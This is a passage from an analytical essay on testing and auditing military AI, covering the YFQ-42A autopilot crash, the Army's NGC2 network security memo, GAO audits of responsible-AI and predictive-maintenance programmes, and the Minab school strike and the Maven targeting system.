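Such an error matters because this kind of autopilot calculates in advance how much force a manoeuvre needs. In level flight, lift must equal the aircraft's mass times gravity. General Atomics' statement does not give the real figures, so the ones here are invented. An aircraft of 5,000 kilograms needs about 49,000 newtons of lift. If the autopilot uses a mass of 4,500 kilograms, it will command only 44,100 newtons, and without a correction the aircraft will sink about 12 metres in the first five seconds. At high altitude there is time to correct the error, but just after takeoff there may not be. An error in the centre of gravity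 also changes how strongly each movement of the controls turns the nose.

In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, attributes the fault to a new autopilot designed for hard turns. It had made only about 43 flights. The company's standard autopilot had made nearly 700,000 flights, but on drones that don't manoeuvre heavily, so its record provided little evidence about the new one.

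With one crash in 43 flights, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a crash per flight is about 11%. Even with no crashes, it would have been about 7%. The repaired autopilot is a different version, so much of the evidence for its reliability has to come from new flights.

Better mission software would not have prevented the crash, because every supplier's program on the YFQ-42A depends on the same flight controls. Separating the mission software from the flight controls doesn't protect against a fault in the controls, but it probably made the repair easier, since engineers could correct the autopilot without rewriting the mission software. Flights resumed on 21 May, 45 days after the crash.

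The mission software did more in later trials. In October, an F-22 pilot sent broad instructions to a single YFQ-44A, which worked out the manoeuvres itself and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to Executive Gov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. How the software interprets an order now matters as much as how well it flies the aircraft. If the pilot says "cover the north", the software may fly perfectly to a different area from the one the pilot meant. A useful measure would be the share of orders the aircraft carried out as the pilot intended.

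Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that several of the aircraft flew in formation on 26 October and practised tactics against opponents beyond visual range, a first for the programme. Shield AI did not specify how many took part, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. The number matters because every pair of aircraft has to stay apart, and the number of pairs rises from one with two aircraft to 28 with eight.

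In November, a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert. The YFQ-44A had already completed live-fire testing in July. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that earlier YFQ-42A flights with inert weapons had checked the aircraft's handling, its data link to the weapon and whether it followed the operator's commands precisely. This gradual approach is sensible. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*, notes that the aircraft fired at a "digital target" in secluded airspace. The target presumably existed only as data, so its identity was whatever the testers had entered. The shot tested the launch and can't show whether the aircraft would tell an enemy fighter from an airliner.

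### The Army's command network

Unlike physical damage to an aircraft, a serious fault in a command network can go unnoticed while everything appears to work. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one shared set of data. In 2025 Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

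On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo about its security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025), another Reuters report, describes three main findings:

- Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need.
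- The system did not log what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security.

One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that the Army still had to assess, so some may have been harmless. The memo concluded that an enemy might gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Collins (2025) reports in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that Chiulli also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

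Such access could be a worse problem for an AI model on the network than a drop in accuracy. An intruder who can change a launcher's recorded position doesn't need to attack the model, because the model will process the false position like any other. Without a log, investigators would struggle to tell the intrusion from a clerical error.

Eleven days after the memo, gun crews at Fort Carson in Colorado used the prototype in a live-fire exercise, Ivy Sting 1. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025) dates the firing to 16 September. According to Anduril, soldiers fired 26 missions alongside crews using the old equipment, and one team struggled with delays while the other fired "digitally in seconds".

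The memo and the exercise are consistent, because crews can fire quickly on a network that lets every user see everything, and skipping access checks may save time. A commander who saw only the firing exercise would have had no reason to suspect the access problem.

Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already addressed the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir replied that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform", which may be true, but the finding was about the whole system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the process had helped the Army triage the vulnerabilities and put mitigations in place, but a mitigation can reduce a risk without removing the flaw.

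The Army documented the early prototype's flaws, which are normal at that stage, and tested later versions over the next ten months in a series of exercises with two infantry divisions. The largest, Project Convergence in July 2026, put the 4th Infantry Division against an opposing force in the California desert. By then the network had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

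Connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the system. Others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. A whiteboard is a sensible backup, but others on the network can't see what is drawn on it, so the shared map becomes less complete when people trust it least. An earlier version of the system required troops to type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, until commanders pushed the vendors to change it.

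The Army has worked on the memo's third finding. An official told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This is real progress, but if the isolated application were the one that sends fire orders, gun crews would have to switch to another method in the middle of a fight.

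The quarantine is evidence that applications are monitored, but it doesn't show that the network now restricts secret data to people with the right clearance or logs what they open. The Army could repeat Chiulli's assessment on the current version and publish only whether each finding is closed, which would reveal little to an enemy.

On 29 July, the Army announced that the network was ready to expand to other units, beginning with the headquarters of I Corps later in the year. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) quotes Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the 4th Infantry Division, describing the network as "functional but not optimized". His division would spend another year refining how it fights with the system. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued in the same announcement that moving too slowly was more dangerous than moving too fast. He may be right about the danger from an enemy,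 but a fault in access control will spread as more headquarters join.

### Scarlet Dragon and the staff of twenty

The Army's best-known claim about AI and staff numbers, that 20 people did the work of 2,000, is older than NGC2. The XVIII Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first test was weak, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Colonel Joe O'Callaghan as saying that it showed "the art of the possible". The Army made the claim about staff numbers two years later.

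Measuring productivity from this comparison with the 2003 invasion would require the number of targets each group handled. If the 2,000 people handled 1,000 targets a day and the 20 handled 100, for example, output per person would rise from half a target a day to five, a tenfold gain instead of a hundredfold one.

The gain also depends on whom the corps counts as staff. If 60 engineers, data specialists and analysts elsewhere supported the team of 20, the real staff was 80, and the gain shrinks to two and a half times with the same invented target numbers. That would still be a large improvement, but it would hardly justify planning to replace 2,000 people with 20.

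Some of this extra work is data preparation. Before Maven can suggest a target, someone has to connect the sensor feeds, link reports about the same object and keep the resulting data up to date. Software can do much of the linking once the feeds are connected. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that the Pentagon pay for data and evaluation support teams at its major commands when it extends such tools. If a command copies the staff of 20 without these teams, its officers may have to clean data instead of checking targets.

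The corps could measure the saving properly by giving two teams the same reports and the same list of real and false targets, with Maven available to only one. Observers would count all the hours worked, including those spent preparing data, and every wrong target each team approved.

### Targets, engineers and jamming

Trial organisers usually have to decide in advance what the targets are and where to put them. This makes scoring possible, but it also changes how people behave. If every object in an exercise is a genuine target, an officer who approves everything will make no mistakes. On a real patrol, the same officer might see hundreds of trucks over three weeks before a launcher appears. Adding those trucks to the exercise would make it slower and duller but much more informative.

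Prepared data create a similar problem for software that learns by trial and error in a simulator. Vasankari found that a lack of realistic simulators and operational data made it hard to transfer such systems to real conditions. Software trained to avoid simulated vessels may never have encountered one adrift with its bow hidden by a wave.

The suppliers' engineers are also often nearby. The Army says that soldiers' feedback let companies make improvements during the NGC2 exercises. This is a good way to develop software, but having engineers on site inflates the reliability figures. Suppose a network fails 12 times in a week. If an engineer on site repairs each fault in ten minutes, the network is available almost 99% of the time. If a unit at the front has to wait six hours for each repair, availability falls to 57% with the same software.

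According to UA.News, Shield AI expects the Air Force to eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. This schedule would rely even more on the company's engineers. In a war, it would also require a secure connection to the airfield every night and enough testing before morning to catch new faults.

Jamming most needs harder testing, because it disrupts the links between all these parts. The Army says its exercises take place in "contested environments", but not how much jamming the soldiers faced. The soldiers who lost access at Project Convergence may just have had poor reception. If so, a determined enemy would have cut off many more.

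Both aircraft are due to join existing aircraft in the Air Force exercise Emerald Flag in December 2026. The organisers could cut the control link without warning the pilots, at a moment when the last order no longer fits the situation. They would then record what each aircraft did, how long its pilot took to notice and whether the aircraft accepted a stop command when the link returned.

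## Audits of AI programmes and of predictive maintenance

Auditors can read internal files and question officials, so they can learn things a field trial can't show, such as whether anyone plans to monitor a system once it is in service. Recent audits of the US Department of Defense mostly found that it had written sensible rules but only partly carried them out. This was true even of maintenance, where a force can check a model's predictions far more easily than in targeting.

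### Ten AI projects out of 378

In May 2021 the deputy defense secretary issued a memo setting out six tenets of "responsible AI", meant to put the department's ethical principles into practice. According to KJZZ, they mainly stress oversight across the department, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. A plan issued in 2022 divided them into 64 pieces of work. The plan was meant to speed up the adoption of AI, on the theory that troops accept software sooner when they have reason to trust it.

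Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's recent review of this work, *Artificial Intelligence*, said that people who build military AI understood the tenets to be important, but that the tenets come from a memo and not a department instruction. *Artificial Intelligence* also notes that the meaning of "responsible" now includes the January 2026 AI strategy's demand for models without suppliers' limits on lawful use.

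For the review, published on 14 October 2026, GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system in service, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the tenets, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

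The six who identified risks may be a good sign, because any system that recognises targets has risks in the field, and a team that reports none may not have looked for them.

The answers about requirements worry me more, because the supplier builds to the requirements and the testers check against them. If the requirements for a launcher detector specify a range and a detection rate but no warning about old data, the supplier can fulfil the contract and the detector can pass its tests without that warning. Not knowing about monitoring is easier to excuse, since some of the projects were at an early stage. Between four and seven projects had at least one of the two problems, depending on how many of the three officials who didn't know about monitoring were also among the four with unaligned requirements.

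The department counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026, and GAO chose ten of them, fewer than 3%. Even in a random sample, three answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 7% to 65%, or roughly 25 to nearly 250 projects. Because GAO did not choose the ten at random, the true share could lie outside that range. If 18 officials in a random sample of 60 gave the same answer, the range would narrow to roughly 20% to 40%.

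Ten cases are still enough to disprove a claim about all AI projects. If the department said that everyone in charge of an AI project knew how it would be monitored, three exceptions would disprove that claim.

GAO's findings about the central office don't depend on the sample. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 pieces of work were incomplete in April 2026, though a training course and a monitoring system each count as one piece. In February the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, or one person for every 126 use cases. Someone who did nothing else could spend about two working days a year on each case. The services and agencies do most of the work, but they are supposed to get guidance from this division.

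The council in which they discuss common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising meetings. Four of the department's components told GAO that during the gap they had difficulties that more collaboration could have eased. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter that sets how often it must meet.

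The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to write a charter and to address the staff shortage, but its AI officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The department had done neither by 22 October, but it had had only eight days. Its response to an earlier recommendation, to set a timeline for defining who belongs to the AI workforce, is more informative. The department partly agreed, planned to assign the job codes by September 2026 and said it needed more money. A year before that date it had given GAO no update, and GAO now wants Congress to consider requiring it to act.

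### The civilian-harm programme

Developers can correct a targeting model only if they know which of its labels were wrong. After an attack, much of that information has to come from the people who assess harm to civilians. In August 2022 the US Department of Defense adopted a plan to prevent, record and respond to such harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025. The department's inspector general found that the department had fully met none of the objectives (DoD OIG, 2026).

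The work had looked better in February 2025. The report's main text counts seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partially complete then, though its appendix lists six and five. The threshold for "mostly complete" was low. An objective qualified if more than half of its actions were at least mostly complete, and an action qualified if more than half of the responsible organisations were at least on track. For example, an objective with ten actions, each assigned to ten commands, would qualify if six commands were on track with each of six actions. The other 64 of the 100 tasks could be off track, and none of the 100 would have to be finished.

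The plan included a data platform on which every command would record civilian harm in the same format. The report's summary describes the platform as on track for first use on 1 October 2025, but according to the appendix, user testing showed that it was still unusable. The Army then stopped funding it, which ended the attempt to build a working tool.

Much of the programme stopped without a formal decision. In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commands on avoiding and investigating harm. More than a year later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision. Meanwhile, the steering committee had stopped meeting, commands had moved many specialists to other jobs, and the Army had halted funding for instructors who teach officers to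 challenge a plan's assumptions, including the identification of a target. The center, which once had 40 civilian staff according to The Intercept (2026), lost many of its people and leaders.

In carrying out the plan, the Joint Staff added standard terms for degrees of confidence to its doctrine but did not set how certain an officer must be before a target counts as positively identified. This gap matters particularly for AI because one command could accept a launcher label at 90% confidence while another demanded 99%. The Joint Staff replied that the plan asked only for standard terminology. That is probably an accurate reading of the plan, but it leaves commands without a common threshold.

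Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, rejected DoD OIG's recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law on civilian harm. He argued that the department already complied because it had appointed the responsible official and the center still had full-time staff. DoD OIG answered that the law also requires that official to oversee a working policy. Both of its recommendations remain unresolved.

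Some critics think the report is too gentle. In The Intercept (2026), the center's former chief of harm assessments calls it a "whitewash" that plays down the damage. Just Security reports concerns about the office's independence because the Pentagon's inspector general was suddenly dismissed and his successor has past ties to the Trump administration. It adds that many of the findings match earlier research by CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in war. If politics did soften the report, its remaining criticisms are more likely to understate the problems than exaggerate them.

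### From a sensor reading to a repair

Maintenance can give developers much better information about a model's mistakes. In predictive maintenance, technicians replace a part when data suggest it will soon fail, rather than repairing it after it breaks or replacing it on a fixed schedule. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) gives the example of a tyre that is replaced every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. With sensor readings and past records, technicians could keep a good tyre longer and replace a bad one sooner. Predictive maintenance doesn't always require AI, because a simple rule about vibration levels may be enough.

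Suppose sensors record the vibration of a helicopter's gearbox in flight. After landing, a technician copies the data to a portable computer, and a model predicts that the gearbox will fail within 50 flight hours. A maintenance officer accepts the prediction and issues a work order. The supply system delivers a spare, and a technician installs it and signs the helicopter off as fit to fly. Finally, somebody records the condition of the old gearbox.

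In 2022 GAO found weak points along most of this thread. Army aviation units had too few portable computers to copy the data. The Navy had increased some sensor readings on ships from one an hour to one a second, but ships have little bandwidth for sending them ashore. The Air Force had no extra spares for predictive work on its KC-135 tankers. Spares are a particular problem because depots overhaul broken parts and reissue them. A unit that requests a gearbox while the old one is still in use has nothing to send back yet, so the force needs more gearboxes in circulation.

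The next version of the model requires a record of the old gearbox's condition, but this record is easy to skip because the helicopter can fly without it.

### What early removal hides

If a technician removes a gearbox because a model warned that it would fail, nobody can observe whether it would have failed. A force therefore sees fewer failures as it gets better at acting on its model's warnings.

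In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 parts would fail this year if left in service. The model flags 80 parts, including 16 of those 20, and technicians remove all 80. Only the four parts the model missed fail in service. The record then depends on how staff treat the removed parts.

| How staff record the 80 removed parts | Failures on record | What a new model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| As parts that did not fail | 4 of 1,000 | The warning signs are harmless |
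| As failures | 84 of 1,000 | All 80 warnings were right |
| Not at all | 4 of 920 | Failures come without the usual signs |
| By what a perfect inspection finds | 20 of 1,000 | 16 warnings were right and 64 were wrong |

Real inspections are less reliable than assumed in the last row. A depot may find a cracked bearing but be unable to tell whether it would have lasted another week or another year. The force could also leave ten of the 80 flagged parts, chosen at random, in place and count how many fail. On average, two would. Letting parts fail is acceptable for a cabin fan but not for a gearbox, so the parts whose failure is most dangerous will tend to have the poorest training data.

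### When a prediction pays

In this example the positive predictive value is 16 out of 80, or 20%. Technicians remove five parts to prevent one failure. If a removal costs *c* and a failure costs *F*, the saving is:

16*F* − 80*c*

This is positive only if *F* is greater than 5*c*, so the model saves money only if a failure costs more than five removals. At $10,000 a removal, the 80 removals cost $800,000. If each failure would have cost $30,000, the force saves $480,000 in failures but loses $320,000 overall. If each would have cost $200,000, the force gains $2.4 million overall. Five removals are worth making to prevent a failure that could kill the crew, whereas a reading lamp can be left in place until it fails.

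Whether the model is worth using also depends on what it replaces. Changing all 1,000 parts on a schedule would take 50 removals for each failure prevented, so the model may look very good compared with the old schedule even if it looks wasteful compared with waiting for breakdowns.

If the depot has only 30 spares, technicians can act on 30 of the 80 flags. If the model does not rank the flags, technicians will prevent six failures on average. A model that found all 20 failing parts but still raised 80 flags would increase that average to 7.5. A model that kept the 16 correct flags but raised only 24 false ones would increase it to 12. With the original model, 50 more spares would increase it to 16. Reducing false alarms can therefore help a good deal even when spares limit the number of repairs.

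### What the services claimed in 2022

The department told the military services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found pilot projects and scattered successes, but no service regularly replaced parts based on predictions. By then the department was spending nearly $90 billion a year to maintain its weapons.

The Army credited predictive maintenance with avoiding four serious aircraft accidents and $215 million in costs on its Blackhawk helicopters over six years. The Navy estimated that it had avoided 29 emergency landings by replacing faulty components, such as cracked bearings, in its H-1 helicopters. The Marine Corps reported 32% less downtime for its amphibious assault vehicles after 18 months.

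These are the services' own figures, and they are hard to compare. The Army's estimate for its Chinook helicopters was $24 million, about a ninth of the Blackhawk figure, although the Chinook work freed more maintenance hours (6,237, compared with 5,324 for the Blackhawk). Most of the Blackhawk figure must therefore have come from something other than labour. Army officials conceded that they had no specific metric and too little historical data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness.

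The claims about avoided accidents have the same weakness as the invented parts data, because nobody can observe an accident that didn't happen. I find the Navy's claim more convincing than most because a cracked bearing is a physical fault that someone can examine, even if the number of emergency landings it would have caused is a guess.

Sometimes the model itself was the problem. When the Navy first tried predictive maintenance aboard a destroyer, the crew did not act on its prompts, partly because the algorithms were wrong. In a second trial on the same ship, with corrected algorithms and some coaching, the crew acted more often. The Navy changed both at once, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. For comparison, GAO cites an airline's claim that over 95% of its maintenance prompts are valid, though a valid prompt may only mean that technicians found some wear.

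### Results since then

GAO made 16 recommendations, four to each service. By its updates of January 2026, GAO had closed nine of them as implemented.

| Recommendation | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one body in charge | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Write a plan with milestones | Done | Open | Done | Done |
| Set measurable goals | Open | Open | Done | Open |
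| Monitor and report results | Open | Open | Done | Open |

All four services reorganised, and three wrote plans, but only the Navy set up a way to find out whether predictive maintenance works. The Army expects its first formal programmes in fiscal year 2027. The Air Force had promised measurable goals by December 2025 and monitoring rules by June 2026, but as of January it had sent GAO no update on either.

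The Navy now tracks measures including maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. In its pilot projects, it had also set targets for the share of maintenance that is reactive, meaning repairs after something breaks. For the F/A-18 fighter, it aimed to cut this share from 40% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. GAO's updates don't report whether it met that target.

A share like this can improve while maintenance gets worse. In the invented example, the model leads to 80 predictive jobs and four reactive ones, so under 5% of the jobs are reactive. If technicians instead removed 500 parts at random, they would prevent ten failures and leave ten. Only 2% of the jobs would then be reactive, but there would be about six times as many jobs and more than twice as many failures.

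No public figures since 2022 show how many failures the services' models have prevented, or how many good parts technicians removed because of them. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Diana Maurer, who directed the 2022 audit, described significant maintenance delays, parts shortages, a lack of trained staff and falling shares of equipment fit for its missions. Readiness might have fallen further without predictive maintenance, so these problems don't show that it failed. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that in August the Air Force was still evaluating AI maintenance tools and trying to understand what data they need.

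### Maintenance compared with targeting

A part that fails in service is hard to overlook, and the depot can take it apart to find out why. A mistaken strike is harder to investigate because the building may be in enemy territory, where targeting staff cannot inspect it. The Intercept reports that the top US commander overseeing the war in Iran said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned data platform could have stored such reports, but someone would still have had to investigate them.

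Mistakes in maintenance are also easier to undo. If a technician removes a sound gearbox, the depot can test it and return it to stock, which takes some labour and a few days. But a fault the model misses can bring down a helicopter. Predictions are riskier when a force uses them to postpone scheduled work. An Army transport unit in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in 2018 by adjusting its schedule for tasks such as oil changes. If its analysis had been wrong, the new schedule would have worn out engines that the old one would have protected.

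Decision authority is also clearer, at least for a single repair. The technician who signs for a gearbox has usually been able to examine it directly, while an officer who approves a strike may have only an image and a database entry. Authority over the whole programme was much less clear in 2022, when the Army and the Marine Corps each had three offices in charge of predictive maintenance, none with enough power to direct it.

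Despite these advantages, three of the four services had still not shown GAO measurable goals for predictive maintenance by January 2026. Targeting staffs, who can rarely examine what they hit, are unlikely to measure their models' mistakes unless ordered to.

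## Investigations of strikes on the wrong target

Targeting staffs seldom learn that they hit the wrong place unless the strike kills enough people to draw outside scrutiny. That happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, when American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Reporters have since reconstructed much of the chain of mistakes from anonymous officials' accounts. Two older cases, the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the Patriot shootdowns of two allied aircraft in 2003, help separate mistakes that involve AI from those that forces made long before they had it.

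### The strike and its investigation

The first strikes near Minab came at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, according to Iranian authorities cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Satellite images suggest at least six precise hits inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and another on the school beside it. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg article based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds.

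The missiles that hit the classrooms appear to have gone where officers aimed them, so more accurate missiles would have hit them too. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had worked out the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Reports differ on how many people died at the Minab school. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, comprising 168 children and 14 teachers. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a lower total of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks that total down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Most reports call it a girls' school, though the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils killed. Bloomberg gives more than 150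 dead, at least 123 of them children. A letter from US senators, published by Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), cites reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. The prosecutor's list is the most detailed, but it comes from one of the governments at war.

Within a week, the US military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that it was responsible. A third stage normally follows, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. His sources called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the Pentagon intended an independent investigation to replace the review.

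The official's point is reasonable, because the agency maintains the target database and would have been examining its own work. But according to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from their interviews. Commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran therefore couldn't use those findings to avoid the same mistake.

Central Command received the investigators' findings in April. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, noted that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike.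 Public knowledge of the investigation's conclusions therefore comes from anonymous officials.

The House's draft defence act would require the Pentagon to give the House armed services committee the investigation's final report within 30 days of completion, according to The Straits Times. In October the Pentagon still described the investigation as "ongoing", so the 30 days might not have begun even if the provision had already been law.

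### How the school stayed on the target list

In 2013 the school building and the naval base stood in the same compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance, according to CNN's report of 7 July, as relayed in Romanian by Antena 3 CNN. Bloomberg dates the completed walls to 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In December 2025, dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard. Evidence that the site had changed use was therefore available for at least eight years before the strike.

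At least one American analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main target database, Bloomberg reports. One of CNN's sources said that the information never reached commanders. The published accounts don't quote the remarks, so it is hard to judge how close the analyst came to preventing the strike. Someone reading "new wall and gate" would still have had to work out what the building was for, while someone reading "now a school" would only have had to correct the database.

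Former military officials told Semafor that analysts missed the changes in the images, and either missed the school or never entered it in US databases, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike*. This account and the 2019 remarks can both be true if one analyst noticed the changes and the others didn't.

The official record still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official explains that specialists designate buildings as targets years in advance, under several layers of oversight. The entry may then go unreviewed until a commander considers a strike. This saves a lot of work in peacetime, because most of the buildings will never be attacked, but it delays the review until just before a war, when staff have the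 least time to do it.

In February 2026, analysts had thousands of records to check. CNN's sources say they had updated the records for most of the mobile and most threatening targets by the time the first bombs fell, but not the record for the fixed site at Minab.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. According to Bloomberg, the uncorrected record went into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

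Bloomberg does not explain how Maven produced the recommendation. A model may have ranked the site, or the software may have just sorted the records by priorities that officers had set. It is also unclear whether any model processed a recent image of the school. It is therefore difficult to say how much AI contributed.

Officials told Bloomberg that the order for such a large attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, had left less time to finalise the targets.

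Specialists in civilian harm could have provided another check. They map the people and buildings around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. According to Straight Arrow News, officials later refilled a few of the posts for the Iran campaign. Bloomberg reported that no specialist reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because someone had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

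Nobody knows whether the specialists would have recognised the school. If each review took one hour, one person would need 25 working weeks to review 1,000 targets, and the original team of ten would need two and a half weeks. So even the full team might have had to choose which targets to review, and an old record describing a building as part of a naval base would have given them little reason to review it first.

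### Did the software warn anyone?

CNN and Bloomberg give different accounts of the warnings. CNN's sources say both the old target database and its partly introduced replacement clearly marked the Iranian data as needing an update before use. A senior officer had to approve such a record before the target could go on the strike list. Two of the sources say senior commanders set the warnings aside for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

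According to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Their reliance resembles automation bias, except that they trusted the absence of a warning instead of following a recommendation.

The two accounts may concern different people using different software. CNN reports that the warnings were in the databases, while Bloomberg describes what staff expected from Maven. If both accounts describe the same people, they seem to contradict each other, because people who have just dismissed a warning can't believe that there was none.

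The two accounts could both be true. Suppose a database marks a record "last verified 2014, recheck before use". A senior officer approves it along with 300 others, and the record moves to Maven without the mark. A staff officer using Maven sees a Revolutionary Guard facility with no warning and assumes that the software has checked it. The senior officer might even have approved the record more readily, expecting someone to check it later. No source has reported this sequence.

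They would be much harder to reconcile if Maven displayed the database's warnings to the same staff who say they relied on it to flag old data. The logs should show whether it did, if they recorded which warnings appeared on whose screen.

The two accounts call for different remedies. If commanders knowingly dismissed the warnings, a rule that nobody may approve an old record without a new image would be more useful than showing the same warnings in Maven, which commanders could also dismiss. If the staff never received a warning, passing on the record's date might have been enough. If both accounts are true, Maven also needs to show that an officer has overridden a warning, who it was and why.

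Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand tools like Maven differently from how the contract does. Palantir may therefore be right about its obligations even if its software misled people by giving no warning.

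After the strike, Palantir added checks to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. The staff had wrongly expected the software to do roughly this. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the checks had already caught some anomalies.

Without figures, it is impossible to tell how well the new checks work. Suppose they flagged 150 of the 183 wrong records in the earlier invented example, along with 300 correct ones. Reviewing all 450 flags at 20 minutes each would take 150 hours. A staff with enough time could remove most of the errors, but a commander in a hurry might dismiss all the flags, as CNN says commanders did with the earlier warnings. Whether the checks would have caught the Minab record depends on their access to recent images or to the system that held the analyst's remarks.

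### The UN mission's conclusion

Bloomberg reports that the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike and another US attack on the same day amounted to war crimes. In its view, the United States had not taken every practicable step to check whether the school was a military target, and this failure "went beyond negligence".

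A mistaken strike is not automatically a war crime. An attacker must take feasible precautions, but a criminal conviction generally requires intent or, on some readings of the law, recklessness. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission's finding therefore supports a prosecution but does not establish that any particular officer is guilty.

CNN's account would help a prosecutor more than Bloomberg's would, because a commander who knew that a record was out of date and approved it anyway looks closer to reckless than a staff officer who wrongly assumed that the software had checked it. But a general warning about old data would not by itself show that the commander knew children were in the building.

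Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. At Minab, the United States chose when to start the war, and the school was at a fixed site. Surprise may have justified attacking many targets at once, but it doesn't explain why this building had to be attacked before anyone had looked at a new image.

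The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians", but the mission's complaint is about whether the military did enough to verify what it was attacking. In July, according to Cohen, President Trump said it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had led to the strike, but he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

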